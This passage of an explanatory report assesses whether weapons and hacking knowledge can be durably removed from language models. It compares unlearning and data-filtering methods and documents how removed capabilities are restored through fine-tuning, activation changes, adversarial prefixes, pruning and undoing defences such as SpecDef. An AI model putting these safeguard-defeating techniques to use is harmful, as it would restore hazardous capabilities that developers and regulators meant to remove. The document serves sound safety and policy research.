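Li and colleagues measured the effect with the multiple-choice test that TIME had described, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which is now a common test for unlearning. Its published version contains 3,668 questions, each checked by at least two experts from different organisations. Publishing real weapons knowledge would have been dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that comes before it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it.

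The researchers also tested whether the public questions were a good proxy for dangerous knowledge by giving Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

They compared RMU with existing methods on the same model. One, LLMU, includes a term that raises the loss on the forget set. Another, SCRUB, pushes the altered model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and towards them on the retain set. The first three columns below give the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would yield 25%. MMLU is a broad test of school and professional subjects. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates the quality of a conversation from 1 to 10.

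| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B after LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 44.7 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 51.2 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, original | 75.3 | 49.7 | 72.6 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 70.6 | 7.59 |
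| Mixtral-8x7B, original | 74.8 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 8.30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 67.1 | 8.17 |

RMU lowered scores on hazardous knowledge almost to the level of guessing, and lowered general-knowledge scores by one or two points. The figures TIME reported in March 2024 came from CUT, which had lowered Yi-34B's general-knowledge score by about four points. LLMU and SCRUB removed less hazardous knowledge than RMU and left Zephyr barely able to hold a conversation. The comparison may be a little unfair to LLMU and SCRUB, since Li and colleagues adapted both methods themselves. SCRUB's designers built it for image classifiers, and it performs poorly without most of the relevant training data, which a company altering its own model would have.

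These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and although the average loss was small, the losses in some subjects were larger. RMU preserved performance in college-level biology and computer science but, like CUT, seriously reduced it in virology and computer security. The researchers attribute this partly to the Wikipedia retain set, which gave the procedure no way to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary virology.

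A side experiment on Zephyr suggests that the damage to other subjects depends on how closely they are related to the one removed. When the researchers made the model forget economics, its score in econometrics fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%. When they made it forget law, its score in jurisprudence, which they had meant to preserve, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. A holder who has to remove weapons knowledge from a medical model would keep more of its medical knowledge if the effect is closer to that of removing economics than to that of removing law.

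### From data to capability

The privacy definition concerns particular data, such as one person's medical record, but a possession ban concerns what a model can do, and no list of documents corresponds exactly to that. Bogen and colleagues argue that even perfect removal of data gives no assurance about outputs, because models generalise from whatever remains. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with permissive licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but some of the pictures were people's own photographs that showed the character. The model can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse when asked.

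The same argument has been made about weapons. A high school chemistry course contains enough information to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, so preventing a model from deriving them this way would mean removing its knowledge of high school chemistry. Knowing a formula is still far from having a usable chemical. How much a model's answer helps also depends on what the user already knows. Someone who has a recipe but can't follow it may need only an explanation of one ordinary reaction.

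*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* warns that a model may rebuild a removed capability because capabilities come from combining many pieces of knowledge across different fields, whereas knowledge itself can be fairly localised. A model that has lost one method of making a chemical, for example, might work out another. Much of the remaining knowledge is also dual-use, meaning it helps both attackers and defenders. Removing it can weaken a safeguard, since a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to recognise and avoid it. The warning about rebuilt capabilities rests mainly on reasoning about how capabilities arise, not on measurements of how often unlearned models rebuild them.

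The argument is stronger for some kinds of help a weapon-maker might want than for others. In the earlier example, doctors and programmers use a company's model, which can also help a novice with a biological weapon. Some of the knowledge involved is specific facts that nobody can derive from general principles, such as the complete genetic sequence of a virus or the exact conditions under which a laboratory procedure works. If the company really removes these facts, the model can't recover them from harmless biology. Li and colleagues think the history of biological weapons programmes could also be removed with little loss to medicine.

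Other knowledge would be much harder to give up. WMDP covers methods for reconstructing viruses from genetic material and for engineering viruses to carry genes into cells. Gene therapy uses the second method, so a doctor may have good reason to ask about it. The model can also explain a difficult paper or suggest why an experiment failed, using general biology and reasoning that the company wants to keep.

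The doctors use the model to search the medical literature, so it regularly reads papers it wasn't trained on. Bogen and colleagues point out that users can put removed information back into a model by including it in a request, and the model can then reason about it as before. A novice could do this too, but would first have to find the right paper and recognise its importance. Unlearning would make the novice's task harder, perhaps hard enough to bring the model below the ban's threshold. A closed-book test like WMDP can't show whether it has, because it doesn't measure how well the model uses documents it is given.

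Cyber skill is even harder to separate. Some of it is factual, such as how a particular hacking tool works or which flaws a program is known to have, and RMU's near-random scores suggest that a model can lose access to much of this. But finding a new flaw mostly requires reading code carefully and noticing where it behaves differently from how its author intended, which is also how programmers look for bugs. This takes very little recall because the code is there to read.

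If the company's model can still correct a customer's code, it can probably still find some of the mistakes an attacker could exploit. Multiple-choice scores don't show how much of this ability the unlearned models kept. Li and colleagues accept that most knowledge of computer security serves both attack and defence, and consider unlearning more promising for biology. To remove cyber skill thoroughly, the company might have to make its model worse at programming in general, which would give customers who write code less reason to use it.

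Li and colleagues suggest that a developer could give ordinary users the unlearned model and reserve the original for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. Under a ban on use, that would reduce the harm to legitimate work. Under a possession ban, the developer may not keep the original for anyone, so expert customers would have to use the altered model too.

### Suppressing a capability or removing it

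Bogen and colleagues use "removal" to mean eliminating the influence of chosen training data on the weights, and "suppression" to mean making certain outputs less likely. By these definitions, safety fine-tuning, raising the loss and RMU are all suppression, since each starts from weights already influenced by the unwanted data. For a treaty, the history of the weights matters less than whether restoring the capability would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it.

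Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU does more than train a model to refuse. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the right answers to WMDP questions from the altered model's activations. If RMU had only suppressed the answers in the model's output, the probe might still have found them. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The nonsense-text attack also failed on the altered Yi-34B, which produced gibberish even after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. That trial covered only one question in each subject, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

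Other evidence suggests suppression. RMU changes only three layers, and Li and colleagues concede that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes a later analysis that found much of the effect comes from noise that the altered layers inject when they detect a hazardous subject. If so, the model still recognises the subject, and the later layers may still hold the knowledge needed to answer but be unable to use it because of the noise.

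A relearning test could distinguish suppression from removal more directly. Engineers would take the altered model and a model of similar general ability that had never learned the material, train both on the same hazardous texts, and record how much training each needed to reach the original model's score. If the altered model needed much less, the capability had only been suppressed. If both needed about the same amount, it had been removed in the sense that matters for a ban. Li and colleagues trained an altered model on the computer security forget set, and its score recovered, but they did not train a second model for comparison. Because the training texts contained the material the altered model was supposed to have lost, the result can't show how much it remembered and how much it learned afresh.

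The comparison model would be expensive because engineers would have to train it from scratch on data without the hazardous material. A cheaper test is to fine-tune the altered model on harmless text unrelated to weapons. If its score on hazardous questions then rises sharply, the text can't have supplied the answers, so the knowledge must have survived in the weights. If the score stays low, the test is inconclusive, because different training might still restore the capability.

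## How easily does a removed capability come back?

RMU soon failed this test. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's inventors had treated and published, using ten harmless examples from the retain set. Its score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, close to the untreated model's 64.4%. The model got roughly 400 more questions right, so most of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights.

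### Recovery without the missing material

The same team tested two other versions of Zephyr. They had trained one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a form of unlearning that raises the loss on hazardous text but limits how far it can rise. They had trained the other only to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that each version answered correctly.

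| What the researchers did to the treated model | RMU | NPO | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned it on ten harmless examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned it on five hazardous examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Changed its activations while it ran | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Put specially chosen text before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleted a small share of its weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

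The RMU version recovered more of the capability than the refusal-trained version every time, although earlier probes of its activations had suggested that RMU was closer to genuine removal. NPO resisted recovery best, but it had lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it by only one point. After fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples, all three versions recovered the capability fully.

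Changing activations, adding text and deleting weights can't teach a model any biology, so the model must have kept any knowledge it recovers in these ways. The added text also overturns a result that favoured RMU in the original trial, where nonsense text failed to get an answer out of the treated Yi-34B after seven hours of computing. Łucki and colleagues redesigned the attack to stop the model from recognising a hazardous subject, and text they tuned on only six questions then worked across the whole test. This fits the explanation that RMU works largely by injecting noise when the model detects such a subject.

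When the team tried to read answers directly from the RMU version's activations, they still found almost nothing. Knowledge can therefore survive in the weights even when examining the activations reveals no trace of it.

All of these methods require access to the weights, and some also use the original model for comparison. RMU was designed to withstand customers who could only send requests to the model, so these methods test it beyond its intended use. The test is still fair for a possession ban, because the holder has the treated weights and, until it deletes them, the original ones too.

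### Facts that come back together

A tester who retrains a model on hazardous material has to distinguish knowledge the model has recovered from knowledge it has just learned. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a way to do this.

They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, which was 1948. If the true answer had been 1949, the model would have trained on different text, and its weights before unlearning would have been slightly different. After successful unlearning, that difference should be gone, and nobody should be able to work out from the weights which year was correct. In symbols, if θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the correct answer, then

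I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They collected facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They made the model unlearn all of them, divided them into five groups, retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Since the four groups can't be used to work out the fifth, any answers the model recovers must have survived the unlearning.

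Most of the removed knowledge came back after retraining. The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and three unlearning methods: RMU, raising the loss on the unwanted text, and training on wrong answers. The researchers retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. One set of questions came from WMDP, with overlapping questions filtered out. For every method, if unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the treated model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

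That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 65% on a test with four options, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 57%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would give, the model has regained about four-fifths of what it lost, which is still far more than it should have regained if the facts had been removed.

Unlearning had probably taught the model a general habit of not producing facts of this kind, so retraining on some of the facts broke the habit and made the others available again.

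Deeb and Roger also tested unlearning on invented facts, the birth years of made-up people, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that unlearning is harder to reverse for facts learned this way than for facts from pre-training. Many unlearning experiments use invented facts so that researchers can be sure what the model knew beforehand. Such experiments may overestimate how hard it would be to reverse the removal of weapons knowledge, which a model normally acquires in pre-training.

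### Defences that depend on the test

Che and colleagues tried existing attacks on eight ways of removing a capability, including RMU, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). According to Łucki and colleagues, all eight were vulnerable, though to varying degrees.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning. The safeguards failed after modest changes to the tests they had originally passed, such as different training settings.

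One important setting is the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each step. A step is one adjustment, usually based on a small batch of examples. Fine-tuning may change too little to restore any of the capability if the rate is very low, and may break the model if it is very high. A designer who tests a defence at only one rate may happen to choose one at which it works, while a holder who wants the capability back can try several and keep the best result.

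### Training against simulated tampering

One response was a training method called TAR, which repeatedly simulates an attempt to fine-tune the model on hazardous text, then adjusts the real model so that the same attempt would make less progress. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and reported that its safeguards held through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

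Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested TAR and nine other earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each version on hazardous biology at five learning rates and counted the steps until it answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. The table shows the average step count over three runs.

| Learning rate (lowest = 1) | Untreated model (starts at 48%) | After RMU (starts at 26%) | After TAR (starts at 29%) |
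|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | not reached in 510 steps | not reached in 510 steps |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 | 20 | 33 | 76 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 | 10 | 23 | 66 |

TAR worked very well at the lowest rate, where the model still scored only 31% after 510 steps. At the other four rates, TAR failed within 126 steps.

The untreated model started at 48%, so even it had to learn something new to reach 60%. Except at the lowest rate, RMU added only 10 to 13 steps to what the untreated model needed, and TAR added 46 to 96. TAR therefore made restoration harder, but the difference would hardly matter to anyone with the weights and a few specialised chips. Rosati and colleagues were promoting their own defence and had some reason to look for weaknesses in TAR, but Qi and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion.

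TAR might improve if it trained against a wider variety of simulated attacks. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that each method of this type has prepared for only a narrow class of attacks. They add that when a defence survives repeated fine-tuning, the model usually loses much of its general knowledge and fluency. Doctors and programmers pay the company in the example for those qualities, so the loss would remove much of its reason for keeping the model.

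### Copying the answers into a fresh model

All of these defences leave the treated weights in use, along with whatever remains hidden in them. A method called UNDO tries to avoid this through distillation, in which engineers train one model to imitate the outputs of another. If the treated model never produces the hazardous knowledge, a fresh model that learns only from its outputs has no opportunity to learn it.

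Starting from a fresh model would take a lot of computing, so UNDO starts from a copy of the treated model and partly scrambles its weights with random noise. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also destroys useful abilities that the engineers then have to train back in. Lee and colleagues proposed the method in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) and reported that it was nearly as durable as retraining without the unwanted material, while using less computing.

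In principle this suits a treaty better than TAR does, because it tries to remove the knowledge rather than hinder its return. But the saving shrinks as the removal becomes more thorough, and even a fraction of the cost of pre-training a leading model is a large sum. The process also leaves the company with the original model, the treated one and the new one, and it would have to delete the first two.

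### Slowing later learning

Rosati and colleagues' own defence makes any later fine-tuning slow. If the loss curves sharply as the weights change, the software has to take small steps, because a large one would overshoot and make the model worse. Let L measure the sharpest curvature. For a loss with a simple bowl shape, even the best standard method needs about

k = √(2Ld²/ε) − 1

steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum, where d is the distance between the starting weights and the best ones. Multiplying L by 10,000 therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 100.

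The defence, called SpecDef, raises L without changing the model's answers. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. SpecDef replaces W with two tables applied in succession. One enormously amplifies parts of the signal and the other shrinks them by the same factor, so together they have the same effect as W. However, splitting W this way makes the loss far more sharply curved when someone tries to train the model.

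SpecDef doesn't change the model's answers, so it doesn't remove knowledge. The researchers applied it to a version of Llama already treated with ELM, an unlearning method. Without SpecDef, that version reached 60% on the biology questions within 20 to 120 training steps. With SpecDef at an amplification of 10,000, its predictions broke down after about ten steps at all five learning rates, and its biology score stayed around 20%. The researchers count a breakdown as a success because it leaves the attacker with a useless model. In a separate test of ordinary ability, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about one point.

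SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, including the company's own. If the company wanted to update its model with new medical literature, it would face the same breakdown as an attacker unless it first undid the defence.

Rosati and colleagues prove in the same paper that SpecDef can be undone. An attacker who understands the method can reduce the model's largest amplification, M, to the kth root of M by making the model about k times larger. If M is 10,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 100, and quadrupling the size reduces it to 10. The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing learning, so a more elaborate version of SpecDef would have the same weakness. The researchers also concede that someone who identifies the paired tables can cancel the change by combining them.

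They recommend such methods mainly for preventing accidents, such as a user weakening a safeguard while fine-tuning for an innocent purpose, and promise much less protection against a determined and skilled attacker. A holder would be better placed than most attackers to undo the defence, because its own engineers would have installed it and would know which layers they had altered.

### Blocking the learning signal

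A more selective approach appeared in September 2026. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to stop a model from learning forbidden material while leaving it able to learn other things. (They are a different group from the inventors of RMU.)

Their method acts on gates, which are parts of a layer that control how much of a signal passes through. In Llama and similar models, a gate with input u has the output

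φ(u) = u / (1 + e^(−u)).

During training, the correction that reaches the weights behind a gate is proportional to the slope of this curve. The slope is 0.5 when u is zero but only about 0.05 in size when u is −4, so the weights behind a gate with a strongly negative input hardly change.

The engineers first fine-tune a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to find out which gates become more active as it learns. They discard the copy, return to the original and train it with the loss

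L = L_suppress + λ₁ × L_seal + λ₂ × L_retain.

The first term discourages forbidden answers and the last protects ordinary ability, much as in other unlearning methods. The middle term is the average of max(0, u − τ)² over the chosen gates when the model reads forbidden text, where u is a gate's input. It pushes these inputs below a negative threshold τ and has no effect on inputs already below it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ (lambda) balance the three terms.

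Li, Wang and colleagues report that sealed models resist restoration better than models treated with earlier methods in most of their comparisons. In the WMDP biology test, they fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on hazardous documents that the defenders had not used. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.1%, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model and 34.8% for one treated with plain RMU. Other teams have restored RMU-treated models with very little effort, so this attack was probably too mild to show how strong the sealing is.

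A harder experiment used facts about invented authors, which the models had never learned. The researchers trained the models on those facts for five rounds, then measured how much of the answers they could extract. Sealing reduced the score from 16.3% to 12.4% for Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. It gave no protection for Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tried, which scored 92.9% when sealed and 90.9% when undefended. The sealed Qwen model scored 45.1% when the defenders had prepared with exactly the facts the attackers later used, but defenders can't normally know those facts in advance.

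The researchers also measured inputs to the chosen gates of a smaller Qwen model before and after an attack. Even before the attack, on average only 3.3% of these inputs were at or below −4. After ten rounds of training, the share was 0.6%. The defence had weakened, and the researchers describe its remaining effect as "residual rather than irreversible".

Sealing has an advantage over SpecDef for a company that wants to keep developing its model. Three sealed models could still learn from economics texts, finishing with almost the same loss as undefended models given the same training.

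### Reapplying the removal

If removal doesn't last, a developer might repeat it whenever necessary. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, show that this can be cheap. Their unlearning method, K-FADE, estimates how much each possible change to the weights would disturb the model's answers on the retain set. It then chooses changes that raise the loss on the forget set with as little disturbance as possible. One step has the form

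new weights = old weights + η × G⁻¹ × g,

where g is the direction that raises the forget-set loss fastest, G describes how sensitive the other answers are, and η (eta) sets the size of the step.

Eight such steps reduced Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, and lowered its general-knowledge score by roughly one point. K-FADE changed the model's answers to ordinary instructions less than RMU did. By the usual measures, K-FADE is among the best unlearning methods.

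Fine-tuning for 200 steps restored nearly all of the biology score in models treated with K-FADE, RMU and ELM. For RMU and ELM, training on Wikipedia articles was enough. K-FADE resisted those articles better, but fine-tuning on harmless virology and biology papers restored the score. The researchers say their method is not an effective defence if an attacker has the weights.

They then tried putting the removal back. Unlearning changes each weight by a certain amount, and the developer can save the full list of changes:

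saved update = unlearned weights − original weights.

Adding this list to the fine-tuned model lowered its biology score again, even when the researchers had fine-tuned it on the hazardous texts themselves. This required only one addition per weight, with no further unlearning. The update from K-FADE worked better for this than those from RMU and ELM.

The procedure would help a holder that wants to comply. A company that regularly updates its model could undo the removal by accident, since even training on Wikipedia text can do so. It could then reapply the saved removal update before returning the model to service. The procedure would not restrain a holder that wants the capability back, because that holder would not reapply the update.

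The saved update also creates a problem under a possession ban, because anyone who has both the update and the unlearned model can subtract the update from the model and get the original weights, apart from small rounding errors. A company that deletes the original model but keeps the update still possesses the original in two parts. A treaty that accepted removal would have to treat the update as a copy of the banned model, or require the company to compute a new update after each change.

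### What restoration costs

According to an August 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, capabilities removed with the best fine-tuning and unlearning methods have consistently been restored within dozens of training steps. Methods designed to resist tampering have lasted several hundred steps at best, among results the reviewers know of that outside testers have confirmed. Removing refusals from open-weight models has also become routine, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

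Designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. These figures are larger than several hundred steps partly because each step uses a batch of examples. The 200 steps in the K-FADE experiment used eight examples each, or 1,600 in all, and several hundred steps with larger batches can easily involve ten thousand. The rest of the gap arises because outsiders try harder to defeat a defence than its designers do.

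Even resistance to thousands of steps might not matter much, because Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of this length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attack that quick would give other governments no time to respond, whereas American officials wanted a delay of about a year at Yongbyon.

Restoring a capability takes suitable training data as well as computing power, and the reviewers say it is unclear how much the need for data would hold an attacker back. It would hardly matter for methods such as RMU, because harmless text is enough to reverse them. With a more durable method, the attacker might have to collect hazardous papers and judge which ones are useful, which takes expertise. But the company that removed the capability would already have such a collection, since it needed a forget set. Unless it deletes the forget set along with the original model,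 it still has most of what it would need to reverse the removal.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this harder. A treaty need not require more than that, since the Chemical Weapons Convention requires only that a converted plant give its owner no head start. On present evidence, removal fails this test because much of the old capability returns after training on very little new material. The reviewers suggest that better methods may be possible, perhaps by running tamper-resistant training for much longer or during pre-training, but also that some kinds of knowledge may be fundamentally impossible to remove deeply once a model has learned them.

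### Small models and quiz scores

Nearly all of these fine-tuning experiments used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, though Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 20 billion in their tests of SpecDef. Such models are much weaker than the leading models a ban would apply to. Larger models might be harder to protect. In the gradient-sealing experiment, the undefended Qwen models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights scored 6.7%, 26.4% and 90.9% after five rounds of training on the invented authors. But the researchers adjusted the learning rate separately for each model, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

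Developers of large models could supply better evidence but seldom publish it. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release to see what it could be made to do.

The measurements are also narrow. Most of the restoration experiments used the WMDP biology questions, and Łucki and colleagues' tests recorded only which of four options the model assigned the highest probability. A model that regains its old score has recovered facts, but it may not have recovered the ability to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work, which is the ability the ban in the example concerns. However, the restored models' general-knowledge scores hardly fell, so there is little sign that restoration damages the other abilities such guidance would require.

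There is less evidence about hacking. Łucki and colleagues put their computer security results in an appendix because the treated and untreated models scored too similarly for stable comparisons. Zephyr-7B answers only about 44% of the computer security questions correctly before any treatment, so there is little capability to remove or restore. An experiment on a model that is good at hacking might give a different result.

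McKinney and colleagues say that pushing models towards random guessing on tests like WMDP is "a poor proxy" for the quality of unlearning. They want future benchmarks to measure how well a treated model withstands a limited amount of fine-tuning, and how much other ability it has lost. Such benchmarks would also need to cover other ways of altering a model, such as merging it with another model or storing its weights at lower precision, which Casper and colleagues say researchers have not yet seriously tested against tamper-resistant defences.

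## Is dangerous knowledge harder to restore if it was never in the training data?

Unlearning starts with a model that has already been trained on the dangerous material, whereas data filtering removes that material before training. If the filter works, the model has no hidden knowledge for fine-tuning to restore, and anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model. Researchers' measurements of how much teaching that takes differ widely.

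### How a filter works

A language model's training data can include hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for sorting them. The filter targets the kind of knowledge that the WMDP biology questions test.

The first stage filters documents using a list of words. The researchers had a language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous topics and then confirm that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. Software then searched every document for these terms, which took very little computation, and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the total.

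In the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier estimated the probability that each remaining document was hazardous. The researchers removed any document with an estimate above roughly 1%, which excluded nearly all borderline cases.

The two stages compensate for each other's errors. In tests, the word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies", which also occur in ordinary medical writing. The classifier can return harmless documents like these to the training data.

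O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered data. For a strongly filtered version, they used only the word list, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. They also made a more lightly filtered version by adding the classifier during the last 50 billion tokens. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

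On the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 53% and the two filtered ones 40% and 41%. The filtered models could have scored this high without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%. The researchers therefore discarded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 35% and 34%. When the models judged each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

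Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but the researchers left virology and medical genomics out of those tests because they overlap so much with WMDP. The doctors in the earlier example would probably notice a loss in those subjects first.

### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the WMDP biology forget set, a collection of 24,453 scientific papers. They went through it twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The models learned some of the material but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier post-training safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

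Fine-tuning on harmless text, in this case Wikipedia articles, restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations when it processes hazardous text. Since harmless text can also reverse RMU, this is good evidence that filtering affects a model's knowledge differently from unlearning.

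The attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much computation, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They expect getting suitable data to be the bigger obstacle. But a developer could keep the documents its filter removed, just as it could keep a forget set after unlearning.

The models in these experiments were also weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. A stronger model might learn faster from the same papers, or work out more from the harmless text that remains.

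### What filtering leaves open

As with unlearning, users can supply the missing information in the request. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking, which interferes with how the model processes the subject, made a filtered model worse at using the abstract. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

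In 2025 the researchers thought this danger was limited, since someone who could find the right paper could read it without the model's help. O'Brien (2026) has since changed his mind, writing on the forum LessWrong that he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of the time. He knows how to program, but AI agents still help him a great deal by running his experiments around the clock. A novice with a collection of papers might likewise get far more from a capable model than from the papers alone.

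He also worried that his work had "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He thinks aggressive filtering may protect open-weight models for a time but will stop working as models improve. A lasting solution would have to prevent a model from learning the dangerous material later and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it, which he thinks needs new science rather than more of the known techniques.

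Filtering also suits some capabilities better than others. Other groups removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can remove precise facts because they come from a small share of the documents, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular documents. If so, filtering, like unlearning, should work better on the facts of virology than on skill at finding software flaws.

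The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their WMDP scores. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

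### Suppression during pre-training

After a filter removes documents on a subject, a model may still learn something about it from the documents that remain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to counteract this by suppressing the subject during pre-training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge because small models can learn a measurable amount of it. They used biology, which is closely related to medicine, to measure how much the method damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

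Glarou and Jaggi ranked web documents by medical content, removed the most medical ones, up to 20% of the text, and trained models on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent to raise the loss on some of the removed documents. They suggest that this works better than gradient ascent on a finished model because ordinary training between the suppression steps maintains the model's other abilities.

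They fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database and counted the tokens the model needed before it could predict other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model could without fine-tuning. The table gives these counts in millions. Token filtering removes individual medical words and passages instead of whole documents. The RMU models had been through document filtering first.

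| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression (DETER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, restoring the dangerous knowledge took over 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with model size. DETER slightly reduced the models' general ability and reduced their ability in biology somewhat more.

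In absolute terms, the protection was still weak. Every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the text the largest one was pre-trained on. At the speed of the attack on the Deep Ignorance models, two chips would process that many tokens in about seven minutes.

The filtered models in Glarou and Jaggi's study also stopped resisting fine-tuning after about 100,000 tokens, whereas those of O'Brien and colleagues resisted it for 300 million. The main reason is probably that the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted the text of papers. A model can get better at predicting that text by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical journals without learning many facts. So a treaty that set a minimum number of tokens would also have to specify what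 the fine-tuned model must then be able to do.

One side experiment shows that testing a model without fine-tuning it can make suppression look stronger than it is. Training software keeps running averages of past updates and uses them to decide the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, the suppression looked far stronger at the end of pre-training, but nearly all of the extra effect disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

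Glarou and Jaggi pre-trained each model from only one random starting point, and nobody has shown that the trend holds for models with more than a billion weights or for weapons knowledge.

### Identical answers, different speeds

All of these results rely on relearning speed as a sign of how much a model knows. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that this sign is unreliable, because two models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds.

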